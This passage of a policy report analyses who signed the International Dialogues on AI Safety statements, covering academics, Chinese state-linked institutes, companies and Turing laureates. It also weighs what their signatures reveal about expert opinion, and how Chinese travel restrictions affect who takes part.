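Five of these people have a second listed role in a different category. Counting every listed role, past or present, changes the totals as follows.

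| Shanghai 2025 | First post only | Every listed role |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 15 | 16 |
| Company | 3 | 5 |
| Government-linked | 5 | 6 |
| Policy or non-profit | 2 | 3 |
| Organiser's staff | 4 | 4 |
| No post listed | 3 | 3 |

Bowman is also a professor at New York University. Hendrycks advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI, and Zhang used to be president of Baidu. Bengio chairs a scientific report that governments commissioned, and Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Counting these roles, the company group grows the most, from three to five. It would reach seven if it included Wei and Hu, who chair groups within a Chinese AI industry alliance.

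A broad definition of "government-linked" would change the results much more. If working at any publicly funded institution were enough, 12 of the 15 signatories in China would qualify, all except Zhu, Tian and Tse. So would Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Trager, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chen, whose universities also receive public money. The narrower definition seems better because the broad one doesn't distinguish Hinton from a former vice foreign minister, though the narrower one probably understates the Chinese state's influence over its universities.

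Another complication is that nine of the 32 signatories, more than a quarter, belonged to an organisation that was running the meeting. Five worked for one of the two Shanghai hosts, and the other four were from SAIF and FAR.AI.

### Criteria that the lists can test

The organisers invited people from third countries, and between five and nine signatories at each meeting worked outside both China and the United States, mostly in Canada and Britain. The lists also show the tilt that Guest and colleagues warned about, as only four of these signatories worked in countries that are not formal American allies: Chen in Switzerland, Mary Robinson in Ireland, and Kwok-Yan Lam and Ong Chen Hui in Singapore. None of the 58 signatories has a listed post in India, Africa or Latin America.

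China-based signatories nevertheless outnumber US-based ones at every meeting after Oxford. In Beijing and Shanghai, this would be true even if everyone without a listed country worked in the United States. The third-country guests may therefore have made the lists more balanced. The guide advised meeting on neutral ground and suggested Singapore or Switzerland, but the organisers have instead alternated between Europe and China.

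Newcomers fell from 54% of the signatories in Beijing to 48% in Venice and 34% in Shanghai, so the group has become more settled. Six people signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Zhang would be a seventh if the Venice list left him off by mistake. Of the 58 signatories, 30 signed only once, but 11 of those first signed in Shanghai, the last of the four meetings, and so had no later statement on these lists to sign.

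A larger share of newcomers work in China when the meeting is held there. Of the 24 newcomers in Beijing and Shanghai, 17 worked in China, compared with four of the 15 in Venice. Travel is a simple explanation, since a Shanghai professor can join a meeting across town more easily than one in Italy. The Chinese side of a list therefore depends partly on where SAIF holds the meeting.

The London statement would have been the best test of the guide's point that a new subject calls for new expertise, because its subject changed from loss of control to cyberattacks and biological misuse. A list with few specialists in either field would suggest that the organisers value continuity more than expertise. But Tsinghua AIR names only the four founders, none of whom is known mainly for work on network security or infectious disease.

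The lists give some evidence that signatories are selected for good connections. They have come from a Singapore government agency, the leadership of the Beijing Academy of AI, and companies that build advanced models. But job titles show access rather than influence. Bowman's title at Anthropic, for example, was member of technical staff, which reveals little about how much the company's leaders listen to him.

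### Criteria that the lists cannot test

Signature lists can't establish whether someone is honest, gets on with others or keeps to the rules. Repeat signatures are weak evidence of these qualities, because organisers would be unlikely to invite back someone who had leaked a private conversation. A single signature doesn't count against anyone, since people may not return because they are busy, change jobs or can't travel.

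Wanting to solve the problem is almost as hard to judge, since everyone on the list has signed a warning about it. Earlier behaviour is a better guide, but the record is mixed. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #13* observed that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had not expressed major concern about such risks before they signed in Beijing. The organisers evidently did not require signatories to have voiced concern publicly. They may have cared more about the two men's positions at their companies, or have known their private views.

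The company signatories support the same conclusion. Of the seven people whose first listed post is at a company, all but Bowman worked in China. Yet in *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) reported knowing of fewer warnings of catastrophe from Chinese company leaders than from senior figures at American AI companies, who had given such warnings repeatedly. If public concern had been the main criterion, the lists would probably lean towards American companies. Guest and Williams also suggested that developers might not want employees to attend in case they revealed the company's internal achievements. That fear could explain refusals in either country, but not why Chinese companies appear more often.

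The signature lists are also poor evidence of whether SAIF selects for mixed views or fluent English. Checking whether it balances hawks and doves would require reading what 58 people have written about the other country, and many have probably written nothing. Publishing a statement in two languages does not show which one the participants spoke while drafting it.

Secrecy limits all of these tests. IDAIS publishes the signatories' names but not those of the Chinese officials who met the scientists, and it does not disclose whether unnamed people attended the drafting sessions. The lists therefore probably overrepresent people who gain from publicity, such as professors and the heads of research institutes, and would omit any serving official or developer's employee who took part on condition of anonymity.

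## Why Turing Award winners and senior academics are recruited first

Turing laureates have been part of IDAIS from the beginning, although the 2023 guide to running such dialogues does not list prizes among the qualities of a good participant. SAIF has not explained why it wants laureates, but the likely reasons are that they attract journalists, get meetings with officials, and make it easier for other people to sign. They can probably also speak openly at less risk than a young researcher or a company employee.

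### What a laureate brings

Journalists have little reason to cover a short text without new data unless somebody famous has signed it. Silicon UK began its list of Beijing signatories with Hinton and Bengio, the "godfathers of AI". It named Yao last, as one of China's top computer scientists, and didn't mention his prize. Futurism began its list of Venice signatories with Hinton, who had only joined remotely, and gave his employer as the "Turing Institute", apparently confusing it with the Turing Award. Yao's title counts for more in China. When Jin (2025) interviewed him for the Chinese business news site Yicai, the headline, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, gave his title but not his name. The organisers therefore gain more from having both Chinese and Western laureates than from adding another Western one.

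Until the Shanghai meeting, IDAIS's own headings referred only to "scientists", although the text below them mentioned the Turing Award winners.

A laureate can also help the group reach officials. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that President Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. They argue that senior Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China by attending the Bletchley summit and signing an international statement on extinction risk, though the topic still ranked below economic growth. In the West, the British government chose Bengio to lead the international scientific report on AI safety.

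It is hard to tell how much of this access comes from the prize. According to IDAIS, the officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. But they might have come without any laureates, because the host was a state-backed institute and a former vice foreign minister was among the signatories. It is also unclear whether such meetings change policy.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, openly intended its one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 to reassure later invitees. It wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, so that each expert would know about the others. Hinton and Bengio head the list, so a younger researcher who signs after them can point to their names when colleagues dismiss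 the subject as science fiction. Yao's name may reassure a Chinese professor more, since the greater worry in China could be how it looks to sign a text with foreigners. But IDAIS does not disclose the order in which people agreed to sign, so there is no direct evidence that the laureates led anyone else to sign.

Senior academics also risk less by signing. Hinton left Google in 2023 and is now an emeritus professor, so he no longer has an employer's products to protect or a promotion to seek. An assistant professor depends on the good opinion of senior colleagues, some of whom may think that talk of extinction discredits the field. A company employee who signs a call for mandatory audits may have to explain it to a manager.

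The contrast with company staff has weakened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, long discussed routinely inside the labs, have reached the public, who increasingly see them as a safety warning. Seniority may also protect people less in China, where university presidents are generally Communist Party officials.

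### A very small pool

By 2026, 81 people had won the Turing Award, including some who have since died, according to Wikipedia's *Turing Award*. The prize covers all of computer science. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS members receive Turing Award for quantum cryptography* reports that the latest went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for work on quantum information. Hinton and Bengio shared theirs with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, but LeCun is a prominent sceptic about extreme risk.

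Few people could be as credible in both China and the West as Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. He spent almost 40 years in the United States before he returned in 2004, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. Since 2018 he has set up four AI institutes in China, and some of his former students hold posts at Stanford and Princeton (TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024)).

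If Yao declined, the organisers could still invite eminent Chinese scientists such as Zhang Ya-Qin, a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. But a Western reader would not rank that title with Hinton's Turing Award, and a list with two laureates from Canada and none from China could look like a Western text that some Chinese colleagues had agreed to support. One person's refusal would do far more damage on the Chinese side than on the Western one. This gives Yao unusual leverage over the wording, though no account of the meetings suggests that he has used it.

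### Do eminent signatories change minds?

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI statement with different signatories, so the evidence comes from related subjects. It offers little support for relying on famous names.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied a related question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about existential risk. The experiments varied the message but not the people behind it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) considers the extinction statement the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for AI risk, yet finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public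 more interested in regulation.

The best evidence in favour of expert signatories concerns how many scientists agree, not how eminent they are. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,104 Americans, in which people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement on climate change also became more likely to believe that it was happening. However, a consensus message conveys what a whole field thinks, which a list of 30 eminent invited guests cannot do.

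Endorsements by particular people or institutions have done worse. Baxter-King (2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic. Endorsements of health measures polarised people by party, backfired or had no effect, whereas guidance and factual information, when they had any effect, moved supporters of both parties by similar amounts. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* describes an experiment in which the journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden did not change participants' views of the candidates but made Trump supporters value the journal's scientific information less. Extreme AI risk has not divided Americans by party as sharply as vaccines or elections, so a laureate's signature is probably less likely to cause a backlash.

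Readers may also pay little attention to who is speaking. In a large American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, participants read short news reports about a climate protest. Adding a scientist who endorsed or joined the protest had no effect on any outcome. Only 29.2% of those who read about the scientist's support mentioned it when they later described the report. All versions included some background on what "scientists say", so the individual scientist may have added little. The same could happen with an AI statement if readers already know that some experts are worried.

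The type of expert may also matter. *Epistemic Communities and Public Support for the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* starts from the expectation that a group's influence depends on how much the public thinks the group knows about the subject. If that is right, a Turing Award should help a statement about AI systems escaping control more than it helps the London statement, half of which is about biology.

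All these studies tested members of the public. A legislator has advisers, hears from lobbyists and can question Hinton in person, so legislators may respond more or less strongly than the public did. Public opinion gives politicians some reason to listen to scientists. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, majorities in most countries trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in policymaking. But the questions were about scientists in general, and a politician can usually find one who disagrees with the laureates.

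### Unanimity by invitation

A more serious objection is that conveners invite people who already share their concern. When everyone they invite signs, a reader learns little about what the field thinks.

Suppose there are ten laureates, and either four or all ten of them are worried about extreme risks from AI (the numbers are invented). The conveners have room for four signatories. If they ask only worried laureates, they get four signatures and no refusals in either case, so nobody can tell from the list whether 40% or 100% of the laureates are worried. If they chose four laureates at random, the result would be informative, because if only four were worried, the chance of picking exactly those four would be 1 in 210.

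| Chance that all four invited laureates sign | Four of ten worried | All ten worried |
|---|---|---|
| Conveners ask only worried laureates | 100% | 100% |
| Conveners choose at random | 1 in 210, about 0.5% | 100% |

The list still shows that at least four laureates must be worried. That minimum is informative for a group of ten, but says almost nothing about a whole research field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 people who wrote AI-related papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Even if all 58 people who signed the first four IDAIS statements were among them, they would make up 0.035% of the total.

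IDAIS probably does not select as strictly as the conveners in the example. Two signatories from Chinese companies had not publicly expressed major concern before signing in Beijing, and some guests may have changed their minds during the discussions. But the 2023 guide recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem, and people who see no problem are unlikely to spend three days on it.

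*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of a Harvard audience surveyed just before an event on AI risk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

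### Laureates who disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. Bengio thinks people exaggerate the split. He told a podcast host, who described the conversation for GZERO Media, that he and LeCun disagree about timing and about whether companies can contain the risk, but agree that it is possible. Both accounts could be true, since something can be possible but extremely unlikely. Even if Bengio describes the disagreement fairly, it matters for a joint statement, because a person who considers the risk negligible has no reason to ask governments for emergency agreements.

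Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 award, disagrees for a different reason. He has argued in public talks that AI will probably succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He accepts much of the forecast that worries Hinton but does not think it would be a disaster. He would presumably see red lines against AI systems that improve themselves or gain power as a mistake.

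Raj Reddy, another laureate, seems to hold a view somewhere in between. In July 2024, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Sun (2024), reporting from Shanghai that week, found Reddy more reserved, saying that everyone was concerned about the risks but that it was still unclear what research and investment were needed to address them.

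None of the three signed any IDAIS statement up to the Shanghai one, and SAIF has not disclosed whether it invited them. The group could hardly have agreed on the texts it published if LeCun and Sutton had taken part.

### What researchers think

Surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field, although they have selection problems too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. The 5% median comes from this survey. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

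About 20,000 researchers received that survey, and roughly one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different questions produced similar answers, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. This addresses the objection about wording better than the one about who took part.

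In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and only 3% named existential risk. These results are consistent with the earlier survey, because someone can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or propaganda next year. They suggest that the London statement, with its focus on human attackers, is closer to what most researchers worry about than the earlier statements.

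Field's smaller survey, with 111 respondents, found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate them, so some evidently believed both. AI safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A convener who invites safety researchers will therefore find agreement much more easily than one who draws on the whole field. The sample included only ten safety researchers, but the gap is large.

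The evidence for China is much more limited. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 8% of the researchers who gave a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China, and all of them had published in English and answered an English questionnaire. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. The first two have taken part in IDAIS, so studies of this kind share IDAIS's bias towards well-known people.

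Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students were most concerned about surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 61% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The respondents were students, not researchers, but IDAIS draws signatories from both universities.

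The surveys from 2023 and 2024 are also old for this field, and opinion may have changed considerably since. None of them supports the idea that researchers are unanimous or that only a tiny fringe worries about extreme risks.

### Agreement across borders

Defenders can reply that the statements are meant to show that serious scientists in rival countries can agree on the same dangers and some of the same remedies, and that this takes only a few signatories on each side, not a majority. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" there. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao reports similar concerns among experts on both sides of other Track II talks, whatever their politics.

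This seems right but incomplete. A government that assumes the other side's scientists see AI safety as a trick to slow their country down has reason to reconsider when Yao signs, even if most of his colleagues would not. A warning also doesn't need majority support to deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* argues, against a 2023 Nature editorial, that existential risk from AI should be taken seriously. Its title sums up the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to merit investigation.

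The reply is weaker when a statement makes claims about experts in general. The Venice signatories, for instance, said that "experts agree" on their forecast about AI surpassing human intelligence, but their signatures show only that they themselves agree. IDAIS also calls its texts "consensus statements", which is accurate for the participants but easy to misread as describing the whole field. The organisers could avoid the problem by writing "we" throughout, as the London signatories mostly did.

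### The same few names

Bengio, Yao and Hinton appear on so many warnings that each new one adds less information. Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan have signed IDAIS statements and co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science*. Zhang Ya-Qin has served as a senior adviser to the international report that Bengio chairs. A policymaker who receives all these documents might think they are independent warnings, when they partly reflect the views of the same people.

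Audiences can also get used to Turing Award winners and senior academics. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) observes that Hinton has given talks under almost the same title since leaving Google. When he gave one in Shanghai in July 2025, scientists and policymakers from many countries "nodded gravely". Dong, who writes for a Tsinghua research centre, thinks this apparent consensus hides a deeper paradox, because experts keep identifying the same shared risks at conference after conference.

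Critics outside the group think too few kinds of people are represented. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued in 2023 that talk of extinction lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) praises the Beijing meeting as proof that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete, but warns that a handful of states, companies and well-known technologists still dominate high-level gatherings. It recommends bringing in more disciplines and countries, which will mean giving some places to people journalists don't know.

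Relying on a few people is also fragile, since Yao was born in 1946 and Hinton in 1947.

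## Chinese signatories: universities, state institutes and companies

Twenty-five people working in mainland China, including Yao, signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Eight have their main post at a university, nine at a research institute that the state funds or directs, and six at a company. The other two are Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the only one of the 25 from a Chinese non-profit.

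| Signatories working in mainland China | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| State-backed institute | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Former official | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 25 |

### Professors and policy advisers

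Five of the eight professors teach at Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Xu Wei and He Tianxing. Yang Yaodong runs a laboratory at Peking University that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong are at Fudan University in Shanghai.

Gao's recruitment is easier to trace than most. Gao co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks with Hinton, Yao, Russell, Song, Xue and Hadfield (University of Oxford, 2024). Those six had all signed an IDAIS statement by then. Gao first signed one fourteen months later, at the dialogue's Shanghai meeting. The conveners probably knew Gao's work already and did not need a host partner to suggest Gao.

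Xue works on policy rather than computer science. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. In April 2026, he spoke about existential risk at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington, as described in Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

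Singer and colleagues also identify Xue as the lead drafter of a working paper, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford signatories, including Yao, had used the same phrase nine months earlier, and it became the title of the Venice statement two months after the working paper. The idea may have passed from the Oxford statement into Chinese policy debate and then into the Venice statement. But economists have long used the term, so Xue could have arrived at it independently.

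Fu Ying is one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. IDAIS lists her without a title, so readers can take her for a private scholar or an unofficial envoy.

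Fu does not always agree with the Western conveners. In a newspaper article in February 2025, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She accepted that such models might be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Five months later, she and Bengio signed the Shanghai statement, which was mainly about AI systems that deceive their developers.

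### State-backed institutes

Of the nine signatories from state-backed institutes, eight came from the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). All three institutes test AI models. According to Singer and colleagues, some tests check for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear.

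The ninth is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models. He had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so its two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, are closer to the government than anyone else on the Chinese side except perhaps Fu. Both also chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. By June 2025 the alliance had persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments. None of these three has had anyone on an IDAIS list, so Wei and Hu may be the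 conveners' closest contact with them.

By June 2025 the US government had put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai the following month. This may be a coincidence, since the listing doesn't restrict joint statements and other institutes were hosting in Shanghai. Still, the listing gives American scientists more reason to consult a lawyer before doing technical work with the academy.

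### Companies

Zhipu AI is the only Chinese company with two signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, who is also a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Tian Tian, who runs the AI security company RealAI, signed in both Beijing and Shanghai and is the only company signatory to sign twice. The sixth company signatory is Edward Tian Suning, an investor who chairs the software company AsiaInfo. Of these companies, only Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun develop large general-purpose models.

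Six of the seven company signatures came from meetings held in China, but more Chinese people of every kind sign at those meetings. Company staff were 4 of the 13 China-based signatories in Beijing, 2 of 15 in Shanghai and 1 of 11 in Venice. The shares in Shanghai and Venice were not very different, so most of the apparent link between company signatures and meetings in China comes from Beijing in 2024. If the seven company signatures were distributed at random among all 43 from China, one or none would be from a European meeting about 21% of the time.

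The shorter journey may partly explain this, as with the newcomers. Foreign travel restrictions are a less likely reason, because the reported limits on private AI companies date from 2025 and 2026, after the Oxford and Venice meetings.

No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Tencent signed any of the first four statements, and Tsinghua IIIS does not mention a company in its account of the London meeting. DeepSeek and Moonshot were young companies when the dialogues began, and few conveners would have thought of DeepSeek before its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Alibaba and Tencent were obvious candidates from the start. Both have signed safety commitments in China, so they don't object to such commitments in general. SAIF may not have invited them, or they may prefer commitments that a Chinese ministry oversees.

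Zhipu has been much more willing to sign international texts. Two months after Zhang Peng signed the red lines in Beijing, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the following year. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang among that appeal's first signatories, as the founder of Z.ai, Zhipu's newer name. Dialogue organizers who invite the companies most willing to sign will therefore keep meeting Zhipu and learn little about the views of its larger competitors.

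### The people who built CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues name four people as notable figures in building the China AI Safety and Development Association: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. All four had signed both the Beijing and Venice statements before CnAISDA's launch in February 2025. (One of the study's three authors, Oliver Guest, had written the 2023 guide for organisers with SAIF's co-founder, so the study does not come from complete outsiders.)

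Some Chinese experts wanted an AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, but CnAISDA was not set up until more than a year later. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, led several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and Zeng announced a network of his own. Because CnAISDA was set up as a network, the government did not have to choose between them.

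Tsinghua is at the centre of the CnAISDA network, whose listed address and telephone number are both at the university. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the network's launch on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

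A document from the launch has much in common with the IDAIS statements. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines, the subject of the Beijing statement, and for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The scientists had discussed such thresholds in Venice. The document also makes the United Nations the main forum for consultation between governments, as the Chinese government usually prefers.

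Of the 25 China-based signatories, 15 hold or have held a post at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, all of which belong to CnAISDA. By inviting them, the conveners reached many of the people who would later represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. The published record doesn't show whether the conveners were good at spotting influential experts or the Chinese government favoured people who already had foreign contacts. In the second case, the dialogues may have helped to make their guests influential.

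The conveners did not reach most of the people who write China's AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries have shaped those rules, and CAICT is the only institution on the signatory lists with a direct link to any of these three bodies. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. They describe the group's concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

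### Permission to travel

Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have for years held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies to limit their foreign travel.

Private AI companies came under pressure later. The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* adds that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no formal ban. The officials feared that travellers would reveal technical secrets, or that a foreign government would detain them as bargaining chips, as China believes happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei in Canada in 2018.

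The Decoder reports that the advice also covered travel to American allies unless the trip was urgent, and gives the example of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025. Travelers had to report in detail on their foreign contacts when they returned (Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*). Under such a rule, even if everyone received permission to attend a private dialogue, Western guests would have to assume that Chinese officials might learn what they had said, and Chinese guests would know that colleagues could report on them.

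China tightened its travel controls in 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, first at DeepSeek and then elsewhere. By late May, people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. Huang (黃, 2026) reported in *怕都跑去美國？*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that in September officials told some executives their spouses and children needed approval too. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every family.

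Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal or Bloomberg. The exception is a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exporting goods or technology in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions "sweeping". Signing a public statement would not seem to break an export rule, but a researcher who described an unpublished method at a closed meeting abroad might worry about breaking one.

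The regulation came too late to affect any of the five dialogues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went to London in April 2026, a year after the first warnings, and Tsinghua published photographs of them there. Senior professors could evidently still travel, even to a close ally of the United States. Company researchers now face more obstacles, so organisers who want a signature from DeepSeek or Alibaba will probably have to hold the meeting in China.

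### What a Chinese participant can sign

No published Chinese rule lists topics on which scientists may not sign statements, and no signatory appears to have described asking permission or refusing to sign a text. The nearest evidence is what Chinese policy experts publicly reject. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, collected some of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

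Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who has not signed an IDAIS statement, favoured exchanges on testing methods and safety incidents, but wrote that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also objected to using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics where both sides clearly share the risk.

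The London statement meets most of these conditions. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories ask leading AI jurisdictions to build "domestic capacity" to test models for dangerous abilities, so neither country would have to let the other inspect its systems. The statement also gives both countries the same responsibility. Its main subject is attacks by non-state groups, which Xiao names among the most pressing risks.

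However, the London signatories went against Cai's advice when they called for delayed releases, especially of open-weight models. China has many of the world's leading developers of these models, so delays would hurt Chinese companies heavily. Yao and Zhang still signed, which shows that Chinese participants can endorse a measure that would harm Chinese industry, at least when it applies equally to everyone.

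Chinese scientists seem much less likely to sign a statement that singles out China or endorses American controls on chip exports. No IDAIS statement has done either, so this is untested.

### Independent scientists or state voices?

Sceptics can draw two arguments from the 2023 guide's warning about Chinese participants' government connections. One is that the signatories repeat what the government already thinks, which would make their agreement worthless as evidence of independent concern. The other is that the signatories would say something different if they were free to.

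Some evidence supports the first suspicion. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese universities' research priorities stay in line with national goals. Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry, and Wei and Hu work for a body under another ministry. The Chinese authorities also don't seem embarrassed by the statements. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, ran a respectful report by Gu on the Shanghai statement, with no critical comment.

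The dates are less favourable to the suspicion. The table compares what signatories said or wrote with official texts that China issued or adopted.

| Date | Signatories | Party and government |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fu leads work on principles for safe and controllable AI | |
| 2021 | Xue chairs the advisory body that publishes the ethical norms | Norms call for AI to stay under human control |
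| May 2023 | Zeng signs the extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and HongJiang Zhang warn of existential risk | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | | China adopts the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm |
| March 2024 | Thirteen China-based people sign the red lines | |
| July 2024 | Yao warns the Shanghai conference about elimination | Party leadership sets a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety |
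| April 2025 | | Politburo study session warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" |

In the Oxford statement, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI published it, four people based in China agreed that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They did so before China's leaders made AI safety a stated priority in July 2024, so they can hardly have been repeating domestic policy. The official explanation of that priority mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not AI systems escaping control.

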